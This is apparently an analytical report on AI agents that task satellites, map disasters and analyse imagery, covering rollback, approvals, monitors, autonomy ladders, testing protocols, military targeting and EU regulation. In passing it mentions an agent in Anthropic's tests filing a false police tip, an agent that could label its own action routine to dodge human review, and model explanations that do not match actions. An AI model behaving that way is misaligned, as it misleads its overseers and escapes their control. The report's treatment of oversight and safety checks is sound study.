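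Some errors will still get through, such as a house that the agent moved by 10 metres. A versioned database keeps every earlier state of each feature, so an editor can restore the old position even months later. As the example of the 500 roads shows, the restore tool should identify the features that other people have changed since and leave those to a person. A rollback also can't correct copies that others have already downloaded, including the maps on people's phones.

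An organisation can require two people to approve any action that no one can reverse. This guards against one person approving a request out of haste or habit, and Hawaii's emergency agency introduced such a rule after the false missile warning. Requiring it for every image would be excessive when SkyFi's prices start at $15, but it makes sense for large orders, deletions and public alerts. Both people need to see the map, because the second approval adds nothing if they each read only "new image of Berlin, 25 km²".

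Logs let people find mistakes and trace their causes. Esri advises recording each decision, when it was made, whether a person or an agent made it, any available reasoning and the action that followed. Anthropic had transcripts of its tests, but nobody noticed the false police tip until staff reviewed them. An automatic check can shorten that delay, for example by notifying a person whenever an agent submits a form or places an order.

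For the Berlin order, the log should contain the place the customer named, the polygon the agent sent, the exact text of the confirmation request and the customer's reply. These entries would show whether the agent asked for permission and what the customer agreed to, but they would not have prevented the mistaken purchase of an image of the sea.

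## Agents that direct satellites or run aboard them

When an agent chooses what a satellite photographs, keeps and sends down, a mistake can cause permanent loss of data. If the agent skips a flooded town, or deletes the image on board, nobody can recover that view. If an agent misreads an archived image, however, someone can analyse it again later.

People also have little time to step in. A satellite in low orbit passes over a ground station four to six times a day, for about ten minutes each time, according to *Satellite constellations are coming* (2021), an article from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. That gives at most about an hour of contact a day, though operators with many stations get more.

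The same bottleneck is the main reason to put AI on board. The University of Edinburgh describes delays of several hours to a few days in getting data to the ground, and expects that operators may in future be able to download only a small fraction of it, so someone or something would have to choose which data to send.

### NAVI-Orbital aboard YAM-9

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Loft Orbital, a company that runs satellites for other organisations, developed NAVI-Orbital, which first ran in orbit in April 2026. It runs on the satellite YAM-9, which carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin AGX, a compact computer with a graphics processor. Loft Orbital's *YAM-9* (2025) reports that the satellite reached orbit on 28 November 2025.

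The language model is Google's Gemma 3, which can also process images and comes in versions small enough to run on a laptop. The system has three agents, according to the news site ScienceAlert. An orchestrator coordinates the run, a detector classifies each image and writes a summary, and a dialogue agent answers operators' questions about the results.

In ground tests, the system classified 88.16% of 7,960 images correctly and got about 940 wrong. The images came from AID, a public collection of aerial scenes in categories such as beach, mountain and residential area. Telling a beach from a mountain is probably easier than the jobs Loft Orbital has in mind, such as spotting oil spills or new construction near a border.

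The system had processed only two live captures in orbit when ScienceAlert reported on it. Both were uncorrected images from the satellite's own camera, and nobody had fine-tuned the model for that camera. Two images are enough to show that the software works in orbit, but too few to estimate its error rate there. The developers call the work a feasibility result and did not test adversarial prompts.

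### When the satellite reports nothing

Loft Orbital wants customers to be able to tell a satellite to watch a coastline and report only when it detects something, such as an oil spill. If no report arrives, the customer can't know whether there was no spill or the satellite missed one.

Suppose a satellite takes 1,000 images of a coast, five of which show a spill, and classifies 88% of each kind correctly. It would flag about four of the five spill images and 119 clean ones. The 88% is NAVI-Orbital's accuracy at sorting scenes, so its rates for spills could be much better or worse. An analyst could check the flagged images and dismiss the false alarms, but if the satellite deletes every image it does not flag, nobody can check the spill image it missed.

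*NAVI-Orbital* describes its approach as semantic compression, in which a text description can replace much of the image data. This saves bandwidth, but an analyst who receives only the text loses the best way to catch a misreading. In the earlier example, where a tool measured a swimming pool as vehicles, the mistake was visible only in the image.

A satellite could instead send a small preview of every image and keep the originals until operators on the ground allow it to delete them. A preview with a sixteenth of the width and height has 1/256 of the pixels, or about 0.4%. It might not show a small spill, but it would show that a "calm sea" was really cloud. Downloading a random sample of the unflagged images at full size would help less with rare events. A sample of 50 from the 877 unflagged images above would have only about a 6% chance of including the missed spill.

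### Which checks a new prompt skips

NAVI-Orbital's developers say that teaching a satellite to recognise something new used to require command sequences, revalidated software and new program files, but now an operator edits a prompt and uploads it. They see it as an advantage that people without expertise in command sequences can also write tasks.

Operators can save bandwidth and work by changing a model's prompt, which may be only a few hundred characters long, instead of retraining the model. *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to update a model in orbit. Operators download full-resolution images, label them, retrain the model and upload its new weights, all within tight limits on bandwidth, power, heat and operating time.

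Part of the old validation tested whether new software would crash, fill the memory or disturb the rest of the spacecraft. A prompt doesn't change the program, so much of that evidence still holds, but not all of it. A prompt that asks for long descriptions makes the computer run longer and produce more heat.

The larger loss is that the task itself may go untested. A team that trains a bridge detector has to collect labelled pictures of bridges, and it can hold some back to measure how many bridges the detector misses. A prompt that asks for bridges needs no labelled pictures, so the operator can use it without ever measuring how many it misses. Specialist review may also disappear once anyone can write the task.

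*Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) tested models with fixed weights on pictures of spacecraft and found that the wording of the prompt materially affected how well they located the spacecraft's parts. An operator who changes "bridge" to "road over water" in a prompt may therefore miss a different share of bridges.

Some prompts are too vague to test. In TechCrunch's *A satellite just learned to find things on its own*, Loft Orbital's head of AI gives the example of asking a satellite to monitor a border and report anything suspicious. Testers can't count what the satellite missed until someone writes down what counts as suspicious.

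For a clear target, an operator could restore the missing test at little cost. NAVI-Orbital's developers already used a flatsat, a working copy of satellite hardware laid out on the ground. The operator could run each new prompt there on archive images from the same camera. If the prompt really missed 5% of bridges, the chance that it would find all the bridges in 59 independent test images, with one in each, would be:

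0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

A test on 59 images of bridges without a miss would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. The operator would also need images without bridges to measure false alarms. A prompt now changes what the satellite looks for, so it should need the same sign-off as any other command.

### Heat, shutdowns and slow replies

Other language models have since run in orbit. Google's *Inside the Gemmaverse* reports that NASA and the companies Satlyt and Starcloud use Gemma there to analyse images, save bandwidth and route messages between satellites.

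*Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a later flight, a 72-hour trial of a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters on two satellites. A typical three-minute session covered only eight images. Running the model raised the temperature around the computer from 45°C to 55°C in 48 seconds. At 55°C, the spacecraft bus, the part of a satellite that supplies power and control, switched the computer off.

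Each shutdown erases the model's unfinished work. OrbitWeaver, software by Huang and colleagues, saves intermediate results to storage so that the model can continue after a restart. In ground tests with recorded interruptions, it finished requests up to four times as fast as the alternatives. It does not make the answers more accurate, and an agent that has 30 images but time to analyze only eight still has to choose which eight.

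Even without interruptions, these models are too slow for some decisions. *Fast Instinct, Slow Reason* reports that one satellite video observation typically lasts 20 to 30 seconds, and that a single turn of a language model took 15.6 to 18.4 seconds on a small computer like those used on satellites. In a separate ground test, *SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) measured average waits of 16 and 29 seconds for the first word of a reply and concluded that such delays rule out time-critical control.

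*Fast Instinct, Slow Reason* assigns the urgent decision to a small program that developers train on the ground and then upload. At 2.5 seconds into each video, the program chooses the settings for tracking vehicles or ships. The language model has the less urgent task of interpreting the mission, such as following the three largest ships.

The developers also tried leaving the settings to the language model by offering the program as a tool it could call. Models with 2 to 27 billion parameters called it in at most three of nine videos, and larger models did not call it more often. The 27-billion-parameter model found 37% of its targets, while a 2-billion-parameter model found 52% when the program ran automatically. The automatic version also held back results until the settings were ready, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable. Still, the main failure was the model not calling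 the program, which a developer can prevent by making the call mandatory.

### Scheduling satellites from the ground

A customer's agent that buys a new capture only submits a request. The operator still decides which satellite takes which picture and when. Agile satellites can turn to point at targets, so the schedule must allow for the time and energy each turn takes, as well as the short period when each target is in view.

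Language models can help schedule satellites without controlling them directly. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Adaptive Heuristic Search for Agile Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the rule that ranks candidate images, and a search program uses the rule to build schedules. The model then revises the rule based on the results. A fixed procedure assigns satellites and times within the limits on turning and energy. Across six scenarios with 50 to 200 imaging tasks, this approach produced 4.3 to 9.6% more benefit on average than the best existing method.

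If the fixed procedure is correct, a bad ranking rule can produce a poor schedule but not one the satellite cannot carry out. A poor schedule can still do harm. For example, if the score is the total benefit of all the images, a schedule that takes many easy images and leaves out a flooded town can score higher than one that includes the town.

TSLC, another scheduling system, uses language models to coordinate planning around customers' orders and tests feasibility with external rules, according to *RSure-Agent*. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) sets out a general version of this arrangement:

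1. The language model proposes a sequence of actions.
2. Deterministic tools check whether the sequence is physically possible, ideally by running it in a simulation of the satellite. If it breaks a limit, the errors go back to the model for another attempt.
3. Flight software or a person on the ground authorises it. Safety classes that people set in advance determine which of the two decides.

Setting the classes in advance matters because an agent that could label its own action "routine" could avoid human review. *From Human Intent to In-Orbit Action* (2026) describes a design for communications satellites that goes further and keeps all the language model's reasoning on the ground. The satellites run only compact policies that have already passed tests in simulation.

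A feasible plan may still not be what the user asked for. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) turns written instructions into spacecraft manoeuvres and keeps the orbital rules outside the language model, which may not have learned them reliably. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) reports that, in a test of 100 instructions, two rounds of correction by a verifier raised the share this system interpreted exactly from 75% to 88%, and five rounds brought no further gain. A misreading can pass the verifier if it produces a valid plan, much as the order for an image of "Berlin" in the Arabian Sea passed every check on price and area.

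### A simple controller that overrides the agent

A feasibility check relies on predictions, but a satellite may not behave as predicted. Run-time assurance protects the satellite while the agent is working. The AI may be too complex to verify fully, so engineers pair it with a backup controller that is simple enough to verify. A monitor compares live measurements with fixed limits and switches control to the backup before the AI can break one. A pointing limit might keep the camera away from the sun, and a memory limit might prevent the AI from overwriting any image that has not yet reached the ground.

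For power, the monitor could let the AI continue for another minute only if:

E − E_step − E_backup ≥ E_min

E is the energy in the battery now, E_step is what the AI will use in the next minute, E_backup is what the backup needs to make the satellite safe, and E_min is the lowest permitted level.

Suppose a satellite's battery holds 50 watt-hours (Wh) and must stay at or above 40 Wh to get the satellite through the Earth's shadow. The AI computer uses 1 Wh a minute. The backup switches the computer off and turns the solar panels to the sun, which takes 2 Wh. If the agent asks for 12 minutes of image analysis, a feasibility check rejects the plan, because 50 − 12 − 2 leaves only 36 Wh. The longest acceptable plan is 8 minutes.

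The agent starts an 8-minute plan, but the computer actually draws 1.5 Wh a minute. After five minutes the battery is down to 42.5 Wh. Another minute followed by the turn, which uses 2 Wh, would leave 42.5 − 1.5 − 2 = 39 Wh, so the backup takes over and the turn leaves the battery at 40.5 Wh. A monitor that waited until the battery reached 40 Wh would have acted too late, because the turn would have taken it to 38 Wh.

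The thermal shutdown on Huang and colleagues' satellites is a cruder protection of the same kind. It cuts the power regardless of what the model is doing, so the researchers needed software to save unfinished work.

Run-time assurance protects the spacecraft and, with the right memory rule, the stored images. It does not ensure that the satellite photographs the right place, since a picture of empty sea may use no more energy than one of a flood. The satellite can also miss the flood if the monitor triggers the backup too easily, for example when one faulty temperature reading triggers it and the backup keeps control until the next ground contact.

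### The Air Target Agent System

In spring 2026, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented the Air Target Agent System, which analyses satellite images on request. They published their study in the journal of a university run by the Aerospace Force of China's military. The *South China Morning Post* covered the system in May (Kong, 2026, *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting*), and The Star carries the full report (*China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance*, 2026).

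A language model splits a request such as "analyse port operations" into detecting ships, classifying them, analysing the docks and predicting traffic. Other agents carry out these tasks, several at a time. The system can also combine satellite data with reports from drones, security cameras and people on the ground.

| Measure in the port test | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the analysis | 342 seconds | 198 seconds |
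| Tasks completed successfully | 70% | 90% |
| Processor (CPU) use | 34.2% | 67.8% |

The news report does not define success. The benchmarks for other agents showed that a completed task can still have a wrong answer, so the 90% may not measure how often the system identified ships correctly.

The phrase "without human intervention" refers to the workflow, in which the system chooses algorithms, coordinates the steps and recovers from faults by itself. In one test, a recognition model could not start because other work was using the graphics processor, so the system switched to a different model. The replacement may make more mistakes on the same ships, so the analyst needs to know about the switch.

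Kong also writes that the system can draw conclusions and "act on them autonomously", but the actions in the published example are all steps in an analysis. The account does not describe the system ordering an attack, choosing whom to attack or commanding a satellite. "Target" in remote sensing can mean any object an analyst wants to find, and the lead researcher's stated goal is to interpret such targets. The military journal makes military use plausible, but the test covered only monitoring a port.

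### Speed and human judgement in military use

One argument for automation is the volume of images. The US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* counts more than 510 satellites that can provide China's military with surveillance and reconnaissance. People cannot study everything such a fleet collects, and ships and aircraft move while people study the images. This is a good reason to automate the search for ships, but a weaker one to automate the decision about what to do with them.

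The port test saved 144 seconds, enough time for a ship at 20 knots to travel about 1.5 km. If the image took three hours to reach the ground, the ship would already have travelled 111 km. Faster analysis therefore matters most when images arrive within minutes or when the satellite analyses them itself.

Some researchers expect conflicts that move too fast for people to manage. A Chinese team that simulated satellites hunting other satellites saw no role for humans in such fights, according to the South China Morning Post's *China develops AI that ‘can use deception to hunt satellites’*. That view concerns spacecraft manoeuvring against each other. An attack on a building usually leaves more time for people to decide, and there may be people inside.

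One argument for human judgement in targeting is that a detector may outline a building correctly without establishing whether it is a barracks or a school, or who is there that day. A commander also has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and can be held responsible for the decision. The Star mentions public concern about AI's possible role in targeting after a strike in February 2026 killed more than 200 children at a primary school in southern Iran. Its report does not establish that AI chose the school as a target, and how the US systems work remains classified.

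Keeping a person in charge may not be enough if the software selects what that person sees. Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (August 2026) described a system that helps commanders and pilots prioritise targets. A commander can reject the first target on the list but may never learn of a warning sign that the software left out.

Greater speed alone can also weaken human review. A system that runs analyses one after another completes about 10 an hour if each takes 342 seconds, and about 18 if each takes 198 seconds. An analyst who needs five minutes to compare each result with the original image can check 12 an hour. The analyst could keep up with the slower system, but with the faster one would have to leave about six results an hour waiting or approve them without looking.

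## Deciding how much an agent may do alone

An emergency service that adopts a flood-mapping agent has to decide which steps the agent may take alone. The agent could find images for an analyst, draft maps for the analyst to correct, or publish maps by itself. Angelidis and colleagues propose that an agent start with little independence, gain more by passing tests, and lose it if it fails one.

### A ladder for crisis mapping

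One proposal has five levels of agent independence, each named for the person's role. The names come from an earlier scheme for AI agents in general. At the "operator" level, for example, the person does the work and the agent assists.

| Rung | Person's role | What the agent does | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Finds scenes and answers simple look-ups | It reports when no suitable scene exists |
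| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a product, such as a flood mask, for the analyst to edit | Accurate products, each with a map of its uncertainty |
| 3 | Consultant | Runs a workflow of many steps and stops at checkpoints | Repeated success on past emergencies (pass^k) and useful abstention |
| 4 | Approver | Makes a map that is ready for release once a person approves it | Agreement with analysts in shadow mode, and high evidence validity |
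| 5 | Observer | Acts without approval | Few rejections during a period of supervised release |

The checkpoints on the third rung let an analyst catch early mistakes that they might miss if they saw only the finished map. If the agent in the invented flood example paused after choosing its images, the analyst could notice that the "before" image came from August.

The ladder covers only analysis and maps. Even an agent on the lowest rung could waste money if its account had permission to order images, so a service has to restrict permissions separately.

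### Does the evidence support only the two lowest rungs?

Angelidis and colleagues conclude that it does, and call the support for those two partial. Finding the right data, the main task on the first rung, already causes many errors. In MapEval, all 11 models did worse when they had to look up information through map services than when they received it with the question. The average drop was 16.5 percentage points.

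In one UnivEARTH test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 38.2% of questions correctly, and 61.5% when it was given the names of the right datasets. Its wrong answers also rose, from 8% to 23.1% of questions, so its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from about 83% to 73%. An analyst who chooses the dataset can therefore expect more answers from the agent, but still has to check them.

Results from GeoNatureAgent favour the second rung. The nine models it tested scored 66 to 90% with partial credit but only 16 to 61% when an answer had to pass every check. Many of the failures were near misses that an analyst might be able to fix. But the second rung also requires an uncertainty map, and none of the twelve benchmarks in the review reports uncertainty with its products, so agents do not fully meet the requirements for this rung either. The two lowest rungs are acceptable mainly because the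 analyst still does or corrects the work.

On the third rung, the problem is that agents fail more often as workflows get longer. On Earth-Bench, GPT-5 correctly answered 81 to 90% of the questions that took three or four tool calls, but none of the three questions that took 19. Three questions are too few to prove much, but DORA showed the same trend with far more tasks.

The review makes an exception on the top rung for small tasks whose errors do little harm and are quick to detect, such as screening images for cloud. Cloud screening fits that description when an archive holds many other images of the place. After a flood there may be only one image, so a service could let the agent sort images by cloud cover but not delete or hide any.

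Some of this evidence is out of date. The models in the twelve studies range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. The review found that accurate models did not reliably decline impossible requests, and it relies partly on that finding to answer people who expect trust to follow from rising accuracy. In *EarthRecord*, which is not among the twelve studies, two newer models declined almost every question that the data could not answer and few of those that it could.

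According to Angelidis and colleagues, no agent has formally passed even the first stage of their tests, because no benchmark reports both repeated success and abstention. *EarthRecord* also weakens this part of the case, since its data could probably supply most of the first-stage measures for current models. However, its few unanswerable questions concern slow changes in the land rather than emergencies.

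The review left out preprints that no venue had accepted. A broader selection of studies would not clearly have made the verdict more favourable, since the best model solved only 32.7% of the tasks in GISAgentBench, one of the excluded preprints.

The case against the fourth rung depends much less on the age of the models. An agent there makes maps that are ready for release, and nobody had published a test of one on past or live emergencies. A service therefore has no measured error rate for maps that rescue teams may act on within minutes, although the lack of tests does not show that current agents would fail. DORA's expert sequences also got about a fifth of the tasks wrong, which is a more direct reason for caution. A language model that planned as well as the expert would still need better image tools.

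### A flood-mapping agent in five stages

Angelidis and colleagues set out the tests as a protocol with five stages.

| Stage | Where the agent works | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Benchmark | On test tasks, some of them unanswerable | Stable results over repeated runs, and abstention above the service's threshold |
| 2. Replay | On archived emergencies | Agreement with the maps that analysts delivered, within the service's tolerance |
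| 3. Shadow mode | On live emergencies, with nothing released | Agreement with analysts across different types of event |
| 4. Supervised release | Inside the normal quality control | Few rejections over a set period |
| 5. Conditional autonomy | On low-consequence tasks only | The service withdraws permission if performance drifts |

An invented agent that maps floods for a regional emergency service could go through them as follows.

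For the benchmark, the service writes 160 answerable tasks and 40 unanswerable ones, such as counting cars in 10-metre images. It runs each task five times, as the protocol recommends. The agent gets 680 of the 800 answerable runs right, or 85%, but it solves only 104 of the 160 tasks all five times, which is a pass^5 of 65%. In a typical round it declines 48 tasks, and 36 of those are unanswerable. Its refusals are therefore right 75% of the time and cover 90% of the unanswerable tasks. Abstention F1 combines the two figures:

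2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

The service also records the agent's confidence and the cost of each correct answer. Repeating the runs can be inexpensive. One run of GeoNatureAgent's 93 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $11.84, so five would cost about $59.

In the replay stage, the service tests the agent on past emergencies, which puts no one at risk. Public archives provide the dated requests, the images available at the time and the maps that analysts delivered. In one replay, the analysts' map shows 40 km² of flooding and the agent's shows 42 km², with 36 km² in common. Together the maps cover 46 km², so the overlap is 36/46, or 78%. The service also measures how long the agent took and how many of its claims someone can reproduce.

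A replay is fair only if the agent has no more information than the analysts had, so the tester has to block later images and news reports. Floods that happened after the language model was trained are the best ones to replay, because the model may have learned the outcomes of earlier floods from published text.

The Copernicus Emergency Management Service, the EU's disaster-mapping service, keeps several thousand files of flood depths, and the only spatial information attached to each is a coordinate in its file name. *EuroFlood* (Hackl, 2026) makes suitable floods easier to find by presenting an open index of which archived floods covered each cell of a grid. A tester could use it to select every archived flood along one river, but would still need the original requests and images. Hackl also compared the archive with an independent database of flood impacts and found stronger agreement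 for river floods, while the results for flash floods were less conclusive. A mismatch with the archive is therefore weaker evidence against the agent when the replayed event is a flash flood.

Angelidis and colleagues covered work up to September 2026 and knew of no published replay or shadow-mode study of an Earth observation agent. No replay study appears to have come out since.

In shadow mode, the agent maps each new flood while the analysts make their own map, and the service releases only theirs. The analysts must not see the agent's map before they finish, or they may copy its mistakes and make it seem more accurate than it is. The protocol also measures how much of the analysts' time the agent saves. Because these analysts work without the agent's map, a second analyst could correct the agent's draft and record how long that takes.

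Once the service is satisfied, the agent's maps enter normal quality control, and the service records how many the reviewers reject and how much correction the rest need. In the last stage, the agent may do a few minor tasks alone, such as sorting new images by cloud cover. Someone still has to check a sample of the results each month to detect drift.

### Thresholds and rare events

The protocol leaves every threshold to the emergency service. This makes sense because a wrong map does more harm in some uses than in others, but a service could set thresholds so lenient that passing means little.

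The number of floods limits which thresholds a service can test. Suppose the agent maps 12 floods in a year of shadow mode without a serious mistake. By the calculation used for the bridge images in the previous section, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%:

0.78¹² ≈ 5%

Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 floods without a failure, or almost five years at this pace. Several services could pool their results if their floods and their sensors were similar. Replay can provide more cases sooner, but it does not test how the agent handles a live emergency where images arrive late or the request changes.

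Developers may also replace the language model before the five years are over. A newer model can do better overall but worse at some steps, as GPT-5.5 did on TerraBench. After such a change, the service should at least rerun the replays, which is quick because it already has the cases.

### Checks on human-made emergency maps

An agent entering the fourth stage would join an existing system of checks. Angelidis and colleagues report that both the map's producer and an independent body check the quality of rapid emergency maps.

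Donezar-Hoyos, Albizua-Huarte and colleagues (2020), in *The Copernicus EMS Validation service as a vector*, describe the independent part at Copernicus. The European Commission has a Validation Service check a sample of the maps, separately from the teams that produced them. Its protocol mainly covers two kinds of accuracy:

- Geometric accuracy concerns position, such as whether the flood outline is in the right place.
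- Thematic accuracy concerns labels, such as whether the land marked as flooded really was.

The validators typically check a map against sharper images than those used to make it, or check a radar result against optical images. In one case, they compared burnt areas mapped from Sentinel-2 with areas that people had outlined on very sharp commercial images.

These checks examine the map, not how someone made it, so an agent's map could go through the same checks. But the agent would have to follow the same conventions, such as the minimum mapping unit, which is the size of the smallest patch that a map shows. In one flood comparison, Donezar-Hoyos and colleagues set it at 10,000 m², the area of 100 Sentinel-2 pixels. If an agent outlines every pool of 500 m², its map will differ from a reference map that follows this rule, even where both are right.

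The definition of a flood is another convention that the service needs to specify before any replay. In a different comparison, the researchers removed "permanent" water, defined as any pixel with a probability of water above 40% in a dataset for 1984 to 2015. In the invented example, meltwater filled 3 km² of meadows every spring. If it stayed for two months a year, the meadows would be wet about 17% of the time and would count as flooded under this rule. A reference map would then show 13 km² of flooding, while an agent that compared images from the same season would report 10 km².

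Checking a sample of maps is also a limited safeguard. Suppose a service releases 200 maps a year, 10 of them have the same fault, and validators check 10 at random. The chance that they see at least one faulty map is about 41%. This check can reveal that an agent needs repair, but most faulty maps will reach users without being sampled. The producer's own check therefore has to catch most errors, and it may need to be more thorough for an agent than for an analyst. A colleague can ask an analyst why they rejected an image, but to check an agent's decision, the colleague needs the log and the image itself, because a language model's explanation may not match what it did.

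The Validation Service's results go only to authorised users and the companies that make the maps. Developers outside that group can't use them to find out how often analysts' maps fail, so they can't compare an agent's failure rate with the analysts'.

### What human approval can catch

Angelidis and colleagues argue that human approval of a long chain of tool calls becomes rubber-stamping when the reviewer lacks the evidence and uncertainty behind the resulting map. This matters because many services would answer concerns about agents by pointing out that a person approves every map. The paper does not measure how often reviewers approve wrong maps, but the task itself makes such mistakes plausible.

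One emergency map that Donezar-Hoyos and colleagues studied had an area of interest of 23,000 km², or 920 squares of 5 by 5 km. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each square would need more than two and a half hours to check them all, and in 20 minutes would see only 120.

An uncertainty map would help the reviewer choose those 120 squares. The reviewer should see the flood mask over dated images from before and after the event, and start where uncertainty is highest and many people live. The reviewer should also pick some squares at random, because image models can produce wrong results with high confidence, especially under cloud. The processing settings also need checking, since inspecting the squares wouldn't reveal an error in calculating the total area.

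Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's result even when evidence contradicts it. A reviewer who sees a finished outline may look for reasons to agree with it, and one who has approved 40 good maps in a row has less reason to study the next. To counter this, the reviewer can mark the water in 30 squares before seeing the agent's mask. At 20 seconds per square, this takes ten minutes and gives the reviewer an independent judgement to compare with the map.

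A service can also measure its reviewers' attention by planting maps with known errors and withdrawing them before release. Suppose reviewers reject 12 of 20 planted maps, or 60%, and 3 of 100 real ones. If real errors are as easy to notice as the planted ones, about five of the 100 real maps were wrong and reviewers approved two of them. Without the planted maps, the service might have mistaken the 3% rejection rate for the error rate. In the fourth stage of the protocol, too, a low rejection rate can mean either good maps or inattentive reviewers.

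Given enough time, experts find errors that programs miss, as they did in GISAgentBench's reference solutions. But those experts were not working in an emergency, and a duty officer during a flood may not be able to follow every step an agent takes.

### When a delay does more harm

Review takes time, and people may need rescue while it goes on. Angelidis and colleagues hold that a confident wrong map does more harm than a late one. That will often be true, but it depends on the delay, the reviewer and the agent. Reviewing a map before release is worthwhile if:

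p × d × C > c × t

Here p is the probability that the map is wrong, d is the share of wrong maps that the reviewer catches, C is the harm a wrong map does, c is the harm from each hour of delay, and t is the review time in hours. The formula assumes that correcting a rejected map takes no extra time.

If one map in five is wrong and a half-hour review catches 60% of the wrong ones, the review is worthwhile when a wrong map does more harm than about four hours of delay (0.5 / (0.2 × 0.6)). A map that sends boats to the wrong side of a city could easily do that much harm. If only one map in 20 is wrong and an inattentive reviewer catches 30% of the wrong ones, the threshold rises to about 33 hours.

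The case for reviewing every map therefore weakens as agents improve, and further if reviewers become careless. A service could shorten the review instead of dropping it. For instance, an analyst could spend five minutes checking the dates, the location and the most populated squares, release the map as provisional, and check the rest afterwards. Rescue teams would get the map sooner, but some might overlook the provisional label or never receive later corrections.

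### Accreditation and space standards

An emergency service could save work if someone else had already tested the agent. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the military and intelligence services, runs one of the few official schemes. In 2024 it announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the agency wanted to set a new government standard for assessing how robust and reliable computer vision models are. NGA (2024) says it evaluates the methods and robustness of the procedures a programme uses to develop and test its model.

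ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to submit computer vision models to a 90-day process. Companies with accredited models may have an advantage in competing for government contracts.

The scheme covers image-recognition models, which an agent might call as tools. Accreditation could give a service more reason to trust a building detector, but it would not show whether an agent gives that detector the right image or passes the right result to the next step. Such mistakes were the most common kind in DORA.

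Europe's space sector has guidelines for machine learning but no finished standard, so each project defines its own. ESA, national space agencies and industry associations develop their common standards through a body called ECSS. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) explains that ECSS's existing software requirements suit deterministic control programs, not systems that learn, so engineers can't use them to verify machine learning for critical applications.

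The handbook advises on choosing data and on training and testing models. It recommends running a model inside a "safety cage", which keeps a system away from dangerous states, as the backup controller in the previous section does. It does not cover category A, the most critical class of software. It also focuses on models trained on data for a specific function, so a developer would find more in it about testing a cloud detector than about testing a language model that plans.

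A standard for machine learning software, including its verification and validation, was in production when ECSS (2025) published its overview of documents. In a separate project, ESA is developing a framework for verification and validation and applying it to unusual spacecraft readings, navigation by camera, and Earth observation. The project's researchers hope to extend the handbook and contribute to an industry-wide standard.

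### Would the EU AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including requirements for accuracy and human oversight. One entry on its high-risk list covers AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance with examples, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Three of them resemble work that a mapping agent might do:

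| Example in the draft | Status |
|---|---|
| Identifying flood-prone regions and suggesting how to reduce the risk, with no link to dispatch | Not high-risk |
| Interpreting flood or wildfire risk before a probable emergency, to help analysts and a commander decide where to place equipment | On the list, but exempt as preparatory work |
| Predicting how a wildfire will spread and clearly recommending where to send staff | High-risk, even though people make the decision |

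An agent that only maps the water after a flood would probably not fall under the high-risk duties, because it does not decide where anyone goes. The duties probably would apply if it also ranked districts by how urgently they needed boats. Splitting the work among several agents would not avoid them, because the European Commission would treat agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system. A mapping agent, a population counter and a ranking agent would all fall under the duties if their combined output set the priorities.

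The distinction between the second and third examples is narrow, since both systems inform people who then decide. A developer can't change a system's category just by adding a person who clicks "approve". The draft states that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, though it can help show that the system does only preparatory work.

The law and the autonomy ladder therefore sort agents differently. An agent on the second rung could be high-risk under the law if it drafts a dispatch plan for a person to edit. An agent that buys satellite images or edits a public map without human approval would not be high-risk for that reason alone, because the law's list is exhaustive and includes neither activity. A service that follows only the law could therefore give such an agent too much freedom.

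The draft is not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The duties will start later than originally planned, on 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gave both dates when they were still a proposal, and they have since become law.

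Systems on the market before the duties start are exempt unless their developers significantly change the design. For high-risk systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. If a company put a dispatch agent for fire services on the market in early 2027, the services might be able to use it for more than three years before the duties applied. The exemption could end sooner if the company replaced the agent's language model and that counted as a significant change.
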